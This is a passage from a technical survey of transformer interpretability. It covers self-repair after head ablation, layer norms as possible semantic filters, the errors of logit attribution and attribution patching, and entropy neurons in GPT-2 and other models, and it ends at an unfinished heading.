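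Copy suppression accounts for part of the repair. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues measured each head's share of the repair by comparing its direct contribution to the logit difference before and after the ablation. The two negative heads accounted for 39%.

Backup heads attend less to names while the name movers are copying them, and more once the name movers are ablated. McDougall and colleagues removed the ablation's effect on the "Mary" direction in the residual stream from the backup heads' queries and left the rest of its effect in place. Most of these heads still compensated about as much as before. Most of the relevant information must therefore be orthogonal to the vector that the lens uses to score "Mary", so we can't tell from that score what activates a backup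 head.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect on general text in several model families. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score after the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed head's own direct contribution. If a head contributed 0.5 points and the score falls by only 0.2, then 0.3 points have been repaired. Many late heads were repaired on average, but rarely in full, and the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

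Part of the repair comes from the final layer norm rather than from other heads or neurons. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the layer norm divides by a smaller number and all the remaining scores grow. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure rough. Some MLP neurons also compensate as the negative heads do, by cancelling less when there is less to cancel.

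Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 learned to use backups because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. That can't be the whole explanation, since Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in Pythia models, which McDougall and colleagues say were trained without dropout.

### Dormant backups or a constant counterweight?

Recent work disagrees about whether compensating heads are inactive until other heads are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, treat them as dormant. They found that removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28, while removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

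To find backups, they ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the rate fell to 40%, which is no better than chance. The 94% is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues had chosen the backups by their effect after the same removal. Adding the heads the method found to an incomplete circuit cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, which is better evidence that the method finds something useful.

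Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is already there in the intact model. Instead of removing a component, they move its activation in steps from its value on one prompt ($\lambda = 1$) to its value on a matching prompt with the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). They found that the contribution $E_r$ of a later component $r$ is close to a straight line:

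$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Suppose that $\text{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.5. The component contributes nothing in the normal run, 0.5 at the midpoint and 1 at the other end. A single ablation would make it look like a backup that has just switched on, although its contribution grows at the same rate all along the line. Gong and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since a head can have no effect in the intact model and still be sensitive to the name movers.

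Most of the evidence comes from true-or-false questions in four newer models, where 68 of 81 components had a slope clearly different from zero. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the values in between fairly well. In GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a line, all with negative slopes. The other three didn't follow a line, so it seems too early to conclude that self-repair has a single explanation. A straight line also doesn't explain why a head responds as it does, whereas copy suppression gives a reason for the negative heads.

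Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to layer norm. This doesn't necessarily contradict the estimate of 30%, because swapping in a value from another prompt may not shorten the residual stream the way an ablation does.

### Consequences for reading and removing heads

Suppose a name mover adds 1 point to the score of "Mary", and a negative head subtracts 0.7 in response. Direct logit attribution assigns the name mover 1 point, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.3, because the negative head's subtraction disappears too. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures what the head writes and the second measures the net effect of removing it.

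A flow graph of the intact run has the same limits as attribution. It can show a name mover head strongly promoting "Mary", but not that the model would perform almost as well without that head. Backup heads may look unimportant in the graph even though they would preserve the answer if the name movers were removed. Ablating one head at a time can miss the importance of both kinds, because the backups compensate for a missing name mover and contribute little when the name movers are intact.

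Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a less serious problem for finding circuits than for measuring effects, because it is usually incomplete and the important heads matter far more than the rest. They recommend path patching, holding layer norm's divisor fixed, and avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream vector most. Comparing the projected flow graphs from before and after an ablation would show which heads now promote "Mary", but VISIT has no built-in way to remove a head, so the user would have to modify the model first.

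## Whether layer norms act as semantic filters

VISIT draws each hidden state as two nodes, one before a layer norm and one after it, and their top tokens can differ. Katz and Belinkov looked for a pattern in these differences by running GPT-2 medium on their 100 CounterFact prompts. They projected the hidden states onto the vocabulary before and after the layer norms that precede attention and the MLPs, and compared each token's probability before and after the norm. They did the same with random vectors as a control.

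At layer 15, the layer norm before attention lowered the probability of function words such as "the", "a" and "not" the most, and raised the probability of content words such as "Microsoft" and "subsidiaries" the most. Katz and Belinkov conclude that layer norms act as *semantic filters* that bring new words to the top of the ranking before each block.

### The evidence at different layers

The table shows the ten highest-ranked tokens before and after the layer norm that precedes attention. To make these lists, Katz and Belinkov averaged the hidden states over the prompts and projected the average.

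| Rank | Layer 15, before | Layer 15, after | Layer 13, before | Layer 13, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English | English | the | abroad |
| 2 | the | Microsoft | not | Microsoft |
| 3 | Microsoft | abroad | abroad | subsidiaries |
| 4 | North | subsidiaries | a | combining |
| 5 | not | North | origin | English |
| 6 | abroad | combining | Microsoft | origin |
| 7 | a | downtown | T | not |
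| 8 | London | Redmond | Europe | Europe |
| 9 | India | origin | U | photographer |
| 10 | origin | London | C | the |

At layer 15, "the", "not" and "a" leave the top ten and "subsidiaries", "combining", "downtown" and "Redmond" enter it, but "India" leaves too. At layer 13, "a" drops out, but "not" only falls from second to seventh place and "the" from first to tenth. Both words are also still in the top ten after the norm before layer 13's MLP.

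The pattern is weaker in later layers. Katz and Belinkov list the ten tokens that lose the most probability at four depths. At layer 5, nearly all of them are function words or punctuation. At layer 17, the list for the attention norm also includes "North", "Google", "South", "company" and "Germany", and at layer 23 it includes "English", "India", "Russian" and "German". The MLP norm at layer 17 lowers the probability of "Boeing", "London" and "hockey". Katz and Belinkov note that the norms in earlier layers demote more prepositions, but still describe layer norms in general as filters.

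CounterFact covers few topics, so "Google" and "Germany" probably rank high on many of its prompts, just as "the" does. The norms might therefore lower words that the model promotes whatever the prompt, rather than function words in particular. Katz and Belinkov partly answer this by reporting that at layer 16, "Microsoft" and "The" both have a high probability before the norm, but the norm raises the probability of "Microsoft" and lowers that of "The".

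One such exception doesn't rule out a selection effect. A token with a probability of 10% can drop by up to 10 percentage points, while one at 0.01% can drop by at most 0.01. The tokens with the largest drops will therefore be ones that started near the top, and nearly any change to the vector would lower some of them.

The lens alone does not produce the pattern, since the changes to random vectors were spread more evenly over the vocabulary. The norm's learned bias is also less likely to be the main cause, because it adds the same vector to every input, including random ones. But random vectors lack most of the structure of real hidden states, such as outlier dimensions. A stricter control would keep the real hidden states and shuffle the norm's gains among the coordinates. If "the" and "not" still fell, the filtering would not depend on the gains GPT-2 learned.

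### Which part of the norm can change the reading?

The lens contains a layer norm of its own, so a vector that has passed through the norm in front of attention gets normalised a second time. The following derivation uses only the definitions of layer norm and the lens. Let $\hat{x} = (x - \mu)/\sigma$ be the hidden state after centring and division, and let $g_1$ and $b_1$ be the gain and bias of the norm in front of attention. Its output is

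$$\mathrm{ln}_1(x) = g_1 \odot \hat{x} + b_1$$

Suppose first that the bias is zero. The final layer norm ignores the length of its input (apart from the tiny constant under the root), so dividing by $\sigma$ beforehand makes no difference:

$$\mathrm{ln}_f(\mathrm{ln}_1(x)) = \mathrm{ln}_f\!\left(\frac{g_1 \odot (x-\mu)}{\sigma}\right) = \mathrm{ln}_f\big(g_1 \odot (x - \mu)\big)$$

If the gain is also the same positive number in every coordinate, the right-hand side equals $\mathrm{ln}_f(x)$, so the readings before and after the norm are identical. Centring alone can't cause a difference, because the lens centres the hidden state in both readings. Any change in the word list must therefore come from unequal gains or from the bias.

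The toy model shows how unequal gains can look like a filter. A norm with gain $(1, \tfrac14, 2)$ and no bias maps the hidden state $(-1, 4, -3)$ to a vector in the direction of $(-1, 1, -6)$, which the lens centres to $(1, 3, -4)$.

| | the | London | Tokyo | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the norm | 43% | 30% | 22% | 6% |
| After, with gain 1 everywhere | 43% | 30% | 22% | 6% |
| After, with gain (1, ¼, 2) | 23% | 32% | 44% | 1% |

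The norm moves "the" from first place to third and "Tokyo" from third to first.

With a non-zero bias, the division matters because it determines how long $g_1 \odot \hat{x}$ is compared with $b_1$. But $\hat{x}$ has length $\sqrt{d}$ for every hidden state, so the norm still applies the same coordinate-wise stretch and shift to $\hat{x}$ on every prompt. The "filter" cannot demote "the" only on factual questions unless $\hat{x}$ itself differs on those questions.

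The layer norm also removes very little. *Dead Directions* (2026) proves that a layer norm's output never varies along one direction, provided no gain is zero. Centring makes the coordinates add up to zero, so the sum of the outputs weighted by $1/g_i$, which undoes the gains, is always the same. In GPT-2 medium, the norm therefore discards one of 1,024 directions, plus the length of the vector. Everything else about "the" is still in the output, and the next matrix can amplify it again. The residual stream also bypasses the norm.

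### Reading a vector that only the next block uses

GPT-2 never multiplies the output of $\mathrm{ln}_1$ by the decoding matrix. It multiplies it by the query, key and value matrices. With $W$ for any of these, and $\mathrm{diag}(g_1)$ for the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere,

$$\mathrm{ln}_1(x)\,W = \hat{x}\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(g_1)\,W\big) + b_1 W$$

One can therefore multiply each row of $W$ by its gain, add $b_1W$ to the matrix's own bias, and set the norm's gain to 1 and its bias to 0. Baroni and colleagues point out that the interpretability library TransformerLens has a function that does this folding. The folded model produces the same outputs as the original, but VISIT's word lists before and after its norm would be identical.

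Conversely, one could choose any non-zero gains, divide the rows of $W$ by them, and get a model with the same behaviour but a completely different "filter". The lists therefore partly reflect how training happened to split one operation between two sets of parameters.

A version of the filter claim survives this objection. The attention block may respond less to function words than to content words, and the gain may be one reason. To test this, one needs a quantity that stays the same under folding. With $\bar{D}_w$ for the centred decoding vector of token $w$, one candidate is

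$$r_w = \frac{\lVert \bar{D}_w\,\mathrm{diag}(g_1)\,W \rVert}{\lVert \bar{D}_w \rVert}$$

This is similar to the ratio that Elhelo and Geva use to find the tokens a head affects most. If $r_w$ were consistently smaller for "the" and "not" than for "Microsoft" and "Redmond", the block would be less sensitive to function words, however one stores the gain. For an attention head, one would use the OV product instead of $W$. For an MLP, one would multiply each neuron's key by the gain before projecting it, a step that the usual readings of keys omit.

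Katz and Belinkov's explanations for the unreadable queries and keys include the fact that GPT-2 never adds them to the residual stream. This also applies to the normalised vectors, but the argument is weaker there because a normalised vector still has the coordinates of the hidden state, only stretched. However, the lens then stretches them again with the gain of the final norm. GPT-2 never applies these two gains in succession, so the words in the "after" column don't correspond to anything the model computes.

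### How much do the gains change?

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) splits layer norm geometrically into a projection, which removes the vector's component along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, and a scaling to length $\sqrt{d}$. It omits the gain and bias for simplicity, though only they could produce VISIT's result. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) includes both. After the projection and scaling, all outputs lie on a sphere within a flat subspace. The gain then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid and tilts the subspace.

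In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models to see how far the norms rotate hidden states. They measured the angle between each hidden state and the vector $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, and the angle between the hidden state and the norm's output. The table shows averages over all layers for five of the models.

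| Model | Norm | Angle to (1, 1, …, 1) | Rotation by the norm before attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Layer norm | 101.5° | 30.5° |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Layer norm | 89.6° | 49.1° |
| Pythia 6.9B | Layer norm | 89.3° | 11.0° |
| Llama 2 7B | RMSNorm | 89.5° | 17.1° |
| Llama 3 8B | RMSNorm | 90.0° | 19.6° |

Centring rotates a vector by the difference between 90° and the vector's angle to $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. In most of the models this rotation is only a degree or two, so Gupta and colleagues call the centring step redundant. In their abstract they say this of all the models, but in GPT-2 XL centring rotates the average hidden state by more than 11°. Dividing by $\sigma$ doesn't change a vector's direction, so most of the 30.5° rotation in GPT-2 XL, and nearly all of the rotation in GPT-Neo, must come from the gain and bias.

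So the learned parameters change the direction of the hidden state, and we would expect its top tokens to change too. A rotation of 30° leaves a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the original, enough for many of the top words to stay while some are replaced. The angles don't show whether the rotation favours content words. A few small gains on outlier dimensions could cause a large rotation, and any words that depend on those dimensions would fall in the ranking as a side effect.

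The measurements also help explain why Katz and Belinkov's results differed so much when they left the final norm out of the projection. The tokens that then lost the most probability included "Zen", "imperialist" and "UNCLASSIFIED" at layer 5, and the code fragment "externalToEVAOnly" at layer 23. Without the final norm, the division by $\sigma$ no longer cancels. In GPT-2 XL, the norm before attention reduces the average length of the hidden state from 237 to 21. After such a reduction, a token that led another by 11 points would lead by about one, and its odds against the other would fall from 60,000 to less than 3. The leading tokens can therefore lose most of their probability even if their order stays the same.

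### RMSNorm

Many newer models use a simpler norm. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), Llama 2 is one of them. RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the coordinates instead of the standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) notes that RMSNorm, unlike layer norm, doesn't subtract the mean and has no learned bias. *Dead Directions* shows that, as long as the gains are non-zero, there is no direction along which RMSNorm's output is constant for every input.

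RMSNorm has no bias, which makes the cancellation argument simpler. The first norm's division always cancels in the lens, so any difference between the readings before and after the norm comes from the gain alone. The 17° and 20° rotations in the Llama models are also due only to the gain. These models would be good for repeating VISIT's measurement, because one could attribute the whole effect to a single vector of learned numbers and then shuffle those numbers as a control. Gupta and colleagues measured only angles and lengths in these models, not words.

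### Frequent words and the bias of the final norm

In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) causally tested how a norm in another part of GPT-2 affects words. They removed the bias from the final layer norm and compared the model's average predictions with the word frequencies in its training data. Without the bias, frequent words became less likely and rare words more likely. The KL divergence between the predictions and the word frequencies rose from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest GPT-2, from 0.14 to 0.34 in GPT-2 medium, and only from 0.14 to 0.17 in the two largest models.

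Perplexity also rose, from 19.4 to 65.9 in the smallest model and from 11.4 to 12.1 in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 XL, reducing the bias to 70% made the generated text more varied while barely raising perplexity. So a norm's learned parameters can affect a recognisable class of words. The evidence for this bias comes from the model's output rather than from a projection of an intermediate vector.

This matters for VISIT because the logit lens includes the final norm and its bias. The bias raises the scores of frequent words in every reading, so "the", "not" and "a" may rank high in the "before" lists partly because of the lens rather than the hidden state. This may explain why function words start near the top, where they have the most probability to lose, but it doesn't explain why they fall, because the bias adds the same amount to a token's score in both readings. Repeating the projections without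 the final bias would test this.

Kobayashi and colleagues removed a bias. A similar experiment with the gains in front of attention would be harder to interpret. Setting all those gains to 1 would probably damage GPT-2, but that would only show that the next matrices were trained with the original gains. The result would support the filter claim only if the damage involved function words in particular, for example if attention heads copied "the" more often.

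### Replacing the division with a constant

Baroni and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 needs layer norm at all once training is finished. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number $\bar{\sigma}$, its average over many tokens:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\bar{\sigma}} + b$$

Removing every norm at once broke the models beyond repair, so they removed one at a time and trained the model for a few steps in between. They started with the norms in front of the MLPs, from the first layer to the last. They then removed the norms in front of attention, which they split into one for queries and keys and another for values, and finally the norm in front of the decoding matrix. They also added a penalty during training to keep the standard deviation of the final hidden state similar across tokens. The process took 300 training steps for the smallest GPT-2 and 800 for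 GPT-2 XL, of about half a million tokens each.

The next table shows how much higher the loss was without the norms than in the better of two models that kept them. One was the original GPT-2, and the other was a copy that Baroni and colleagues trained for the same number of steps. They trained on OpenWebText. The Pile is a more varied collection, from which they removed texts with tokens that don't occur in OpenWebText.

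| Model | OpenWebText | Filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | +0.067 | +0.086 |
| GPT-2 medium | +0.025 | +0.096 |
| GPT-2 large | +0.014 | +0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.025 | +0.025 |

An increase of 0.025 in the loss raises perplexity by about 2.6%, and an increase of 0.096 raises it by about 10%. The gap in loss is small, but it doesn't seem to disappear with more training, since it stayed about the same in longer runs.

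GPT-2 XL failed badly on a few texts from the unfiltered Pile. Its average loss on that dataset was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original model, although the median losses were similar. Three of 10,000 samples caused the difference. In each of them, the failure began at a whitespace or control character after a line break, a combination that was missing from the training data. The loss on some later tokens reached hundreds of thousands, whereas guessing evenly among all 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8.

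The likely reason is that nothing limits the length of the hidden state any more. With layer norm, the final vector in GPT-2 XL has a length of 40 before the gain, which limits the size of the scores. With a constant divisor, a hidden state a thousand times longer than usual gives scores about a thousand times larger, and the model assigns nearly all the probability to its top token. The division therefore seems to protect the model on unusual inputs, even if it adds little on ordinary text.

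Baroni and colleagues conclude that layer norm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". Their experiment supports this for the division by $\sigma$, provided that the other weights can adapt. Their replacement keeps the centring, the gain and the bias. Since VISIT's effect can come only from the gain and the bias, the experiment does not test the filter claim. If the bias is zero, the original norm and its replacement give the same lens reading of the same hidden state.

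Removing layer norm does affect a model's word predictions in one way, by making the model overconfident. The next section covers this effect, which involves the final norm and a group of neurons in the last MLP.

### The error of direct logit attribution

Models without layer norm are also useful for checking other interpretability methods, such as direct logit attribution, which holds the final norm's divisor fixed. Researchers often use a head's contribution as an estimate of how much the score would fall if they removed the head's output from the final hidden state. Baroni and colleagues call the true change the head's *direct effect*. With $r$ for the final hidden state and $c$ for the head's output, it is

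$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \mathrm{ln}_f(r)\,D - \mathrm{ln}_f(r - c)\,D$$

Removing $c$ changes the divisor, and the attribution does not account for this change. In the toy model, the hidden state $(3, 1, -1)$ was the sum of $u = (3, 0, -3)$ and $v = (0, 1, 2)$. The table compares the two measures for the score of "Tokyo".

| Part | Attribution | Direct effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 3.7 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
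| $v$ | −1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The errors add up to 2.4 and the direct effects to 4.9, so the attribution is off by about 50% of the average effect.

Baroni and colleagues calculated the same ratio for the attention heads of the smallest GPT-2, using the score of the correct next token in 1,000 texts of 512 tokens each. The average error was 49% of the average direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. In the model they had trained further with its norms in place, the error was 58%. Without layer norm, the error was 0% because the final scores are then a linear function of the components.

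Removing a single head hardly changes the length of the final hidden state, but it can cause an error of this size because a smaller divisor enlarges all the other contributions. This enlargement is the layer-norm part of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured. Suppose a head adds 0.2 points to a token's score and all the other components together add 20. If removing the head reduces the divisor by 0.5%, the other contributions grow to 20.1 points. The score then falls by only 0.1, half of what the attribution predicts.

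The 49% is an average over heads and texts, weighted toward large effects, so the error for a particular head may be much smaller or larger. It may also be too high for comparisons between two tokens. The error for a token is proportional to the score that token gets from the remaining components. If "Mary" and "John" both get about 20 points from those components, both scores shift by about 0.1, and the difference between them hardly changes. Wang and colleagues use such differences in their experiments on indirect objects, so the error in their attributions may be below 49%.

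Even in a model without layer norm, attribution misses indirect effects such as the response of backup heads. The models without layer norm also aren't the original GPT-2, and Baroni and colleagues write that the internals are similar but advise caution when using one in place of the other.

### Attribution patching

Layer norm was also a suspect in the errors of *attribution patching*, a faster approximation of activation patching. Instead of running the model again for every patched vector, it estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes how a tiny change in each vector would affect the output. With $a$ for a vector inside the model and $f$ for the output being measured, such as the difference between the scores of two names, the estimate is

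$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a f(x_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

This assumes that the output changes linearly between the two values of $a$. With layer norm, that assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose the corrupted hidden state in the toy model is $(-3, 0, 3)$, which decodes to "cat", and the clean one is $(3, 0, -3)$, which decodes to "Tokyo". A tiny step from the corrupted state towards the clean one only makes the vector shorter. Layer norm's output doesn't depend on the vector's length, so the derivative in this direction is zero and attribution patching predicts no effect, even though copying the whole clean state would change the answer from "cat" to "Tokyo".

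To find out how much of the error comes from layer norm, Baroni and colleagues compared both kinds of patching on 480 indirect-object prompts in the smallest GPT-2, with and without its norms. They patched the residual stream in front of each block, where attribution patching is known to work particularly poorly. The estimates were no better without layer norm, which suggests that it is not the main source of the error. For each layer, the researchers subtracted the total error in the model without norms from the error in the one they had trained further with norms. The average improvement from removing the norms was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers.

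The remaining nonlinear steps in GPT-2 are the softmax in attention and the activation function in the MLPs, and one or both probably cause most of the error. A patch to the residual stream in an early layer passes through many of these steps before it reaches the output. The softmax can also turn a gradual change in a query into an abrupt switch of attention from "John" to "Mary", which a straight line fits poorly.

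## Neurons that are active on nearly every input

While looking through flow graphs for many prompts, Katz and Belinkov noticed that a few MLP neurons were active in nearly all of them. They checked this in GPT-2 medium by ranking the 4,096 neurons in each layer by activation on their 100 CounterFact prompts. Each of the last six layers, 18 to 23, has at least one neuron that ranked in the top 100 on more than 85% of the prompts. If all neurons were equally likely to rank in the top 100, each would do so on only 2.4% of prompts.

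Katz and Belinkov call these *regularization neurons*. Their output vectors are unusually long, but their projections onto the vocabulary are closer to uniform than those of other neurons. In each of the six layers, at least one of these neurons has function words as its highest-ranked words. Function words are never the right answer on these prompts, so Katz and Belinkov conclude that the neurons probably don't change the final probabilities much.

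Katz and Belinkov plotted the weights of the regularization neurons in layer 19 and found three coordinates far larger than all the others. Two randomly chosen neurons from the same layer had no such outliers. Because the regularization neurons are so active, they add large amounts to these three coordinates on almost every prompt. This helps create the *outlier dimensions* (also called rogue dimensions) that earlier studies had found in hidden states. According to Katz and Belinkov's summary of those studies, ignoring outlier dimensions can make similarity scores between hidden states more meaningful, but removing them from the model's computation makes the model perform much worse.

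The paper suggests that the neurons have a regularizing role or act as "a sort of bias" that adds a constant to the residual stream. It includes no ablation of the neurons to test this and doesn't specify what they would regularize.

These neurons also take up space in VISIT's graphs, which show the most active neurons in each MLP. VISIT therefore uses shades of grey for the edges that add vectors together, with darker shades for vectors whose projections are less uniform. A thick, pale edge represents a long vector whose projection is nearly uniform across the vocabulary.

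### Flat projections and function words

Outlier weights can flatten a projection by themselves. Suppose three of a neuron's 1,024 output weights are 10 and the rest have a typical size of 0.1. The standard deviation is then about 0.55, so the lens scales the ordinary weights to a typical size of 0.18, rather than the 1 it would give them without the outliers. The differences that the ordinary weights create between word scores are therefore 5.5 times smaller, and the projection will be nearly flat unless the three large weights also raise some words' scores above others.

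The function words may also come from the lens, since the bias of the final layer norm raises the scores of frequent words, as Kobayashi and colleagues found. If a neuron's output vector adds the same amount to every word's score, the bias alone determines the ranking, and "the" and "a" could top the list.

If a neuron's projection is flat, its direct effect on the scores is small. If the neuron has activation $m$, its output vector has standard deviation $\sigma_v$, and the final hidden state has standard deviation $\sigma$, the differences it adds between scores are $m\sigma_v/\sigma$ times those in its projection without the bias. This factor is below 1 as long as the neuron's contribution is shorter than the hidden state, so the true contribution is usually even flatter than the projection. But a long vector can also change $\sigma$, which affects the scores of all tokens.

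The neurons may not add a constant, because an activation could vary between 3 and 12 and still rank in the top 100 on every prompt. Katz and Belinkov also recorded only the last token of each prompt, where GPT-2 is about to name a city, company or language. A neuron that is active only in this situation would seem always active. Measuring activations at every position of ordinary text would be a better test.

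### Directions that barely affect the scores

In 2024, Wes Gurnee and seven co-authors described neurons in GPT-2 with long output vectors and little effect on particular words, and called them *entropy neurons*. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_w p_w \ln p_w$$

The entropy of the model's output is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Increasing the activation of these neurons changed this entropy more than increasing the activation of other neurons did. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explained how.

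To find entropy neurons in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, Stolfo and colleagues looked for long output vectors with a low value of

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(v) = \mathrm{Var}_w\!\left(\frac{D_w \cdot v}{\lVert D_w \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the neuron's output vector and the decoding vector of token $w$. If it is nearly the same for all tokens, the neuron raises or lowers all scores by similar amounts, which barely changes the probabilities after the softmax. But weight decay penalises long vectors during training, so a long output vector that did nothing should have shrunk. Stolfo and colleagues therefore suspected that these neurons affect the output in some other way.

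Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to split the decoding matrix into directions of different strength, as in Miyashita's study. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 of these directions. Their strength drops sharply near number 755 and is close to zero for the last dozen or so. A hidden state can change a great deal along these last directions with hardly any direct effect on the scores. Stolfo and colleagues call them an *effective null space*, and the entropy neurons' output vectors lie almost entirely within it.

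A neuron that writes along these directions makes the hidden state longer, so the final layer norm divides by a larger number and shrinks everything else in the hidden state. The scores of all tokens then move closer together, and the model becomes less confident.

To show this in the toy model, we add two coordinates that are zero in every token's vector. The hidden state is $(2, 0, -2, 0, 0)$, and a neuron has the output vector $(0, 0, 0, 1, -1)$. The gain is again 1 and the bias is 0.

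| Activation | Divisor $\sigma$ | Tokyo | London | the | cat | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 | 80% | 16% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.79 | 69% | 23% | 7% | 0.8% | 0.82 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 56% | 27% | 14% | 3% | 1.06 |

The neuron lowers the probability of "Tokyo" from 80% to 56% without changing the ranking of the tokens. Neither direct logit attribution nor the logit lens would reveal that the neuron has any effect, because the first gives it a contribution of zero to every token and the second decodes its output vector to a uniform distribution.

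A vector in the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ would not work, because layer norm removes it before computing $\sigma$.

### Separating the two effects

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron's activation to its average and measured how much the loss changed, once with the final norm free to respond and once with its divisor fixed. With $x$ for the original final hidden state, $x'$ for the one after the ablation, and $L$ for the loss, the two measures are

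$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|L(x) - L(x')\big|, \qquad \mathrm{DE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|L(x) - L_{\sigma(x)}(x')\big|$$

The subscript means that the norm still divides by the standard deviation of $x$. TE is the *total effect* and DE the *direct effect*. (Baroni and colleagues use "direct effect" for a quantity that includes the change in the divisor.)

Suppose the neuron in the toy model has an average activation of 2 but activates at 4 on this prompt, and the correct token is "Tokyo". Ablating the neuron raises the probability of "Tokyo" from 56% to 69%, which lowers the loss by 0.22. This is the total effect. With the divisor fixed at 2.83, the ablation does not change the loss, so the direct effect is 0.

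The researchers compared six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen ones on 25,600 tokens of web text. For the random neurons, the total effect (TE) and direct effect (DE) were about the same. For the entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it. Across the whole last layer, the neurons that wrote most strongly along the ignored directions also had the largest share of their effect, $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$, go through the final norm.

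Entropy neurons were found in GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 2 7B. LLaMA models use RMSNorm, which also divides by the vector's size, so the same mechanism works. The final norm accounted for around 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, LLaMA 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models, where the mechanism leaves most of the effect unexplained. These percentages are not strict shares of a total, because the direct effect and the effect through the norm can have opposite signs. The direct effect can then be larger than the total effect, which makes the "share" negative.

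Dropout may be one reason for the differences. Stolfo and colleagues compared versions of Pythia 160M trained with and without dropout, and found that the decoding matrix had smaller singular values in the version with dropout. The gap was widest for the ten or so smallest values. They suggest that dropout encourages the model to store information redundantly, which leaves some directions of the decoding matrix unused. They compared only two models and didn't test whether the version with dropout had stronger entropy neurons.

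### What the neurons respond to

Reducing confidence is a form of hedging. In the toy model, raising the neuron's activation from 2 to 4 increases the loss by 0.22 if the correct token is "Tokyo" but lowers it by 1.4 if it is "cat".

Stolfo and colleagues saw the same pattern in neuron 2378 of layer 11 (11.2378) in GPT-2 small. When they capped its activation at the average, the loss fell slightly on tokens that GPT-2 had predicted correctly and rose on tokens where it had confidently predicted something else. In one example, GPT-2 confidently but wrongly continues the fragment "Mes" with "otherapy". The neuron is very active there and prevents a larger loss.

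Models are also confident on repeated text. When a passage repeats, *induction heads* in GPT-2 find the earlier occurrence and promote the token that followed it. The researchers made inputs by writing 100 tokens of web text twice. In the second half, the loss and entropy fell, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Capping neuron 11.2378 at its average from the first half reduced the entropy by up to 70%. On ordinary text that repeated a sequence of six tokens, capping it reduced the entropy by up to 20%.

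To check whether induction heads cause this activity, they also forced a head to attend to the first token of the text, where such heads usually attend when they have nothing to copy. Doing this to the strongest induction head, 5.1, lowered the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Replacing the head's output with its average over the repeated halves left the activation at about 8. So the neuron seems to respond mostly to a general signal that the text is repeating, not to the particular token the head is copying. The signal probably passes through other components first, because the head's direct contribution to the neuron is often negative.

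Neuron 11.2870, by contrast, is active during the first few tokens of a repetition and then becomes less active. This makes sense because it is hardest to tell at the start whether text is repeating. After "Mr. Smith", a second "Mr." could introduce someone else.

These experiments are hard to reconcile with the idea that these neurons only add a constant. Replacing a constant activation with its average would do nothing, but this ablation changes the loss, so the variation in these neurons' activations matters. Testing whether their average activation also matters would require setting the activation to zero.

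### Token frequency neurons

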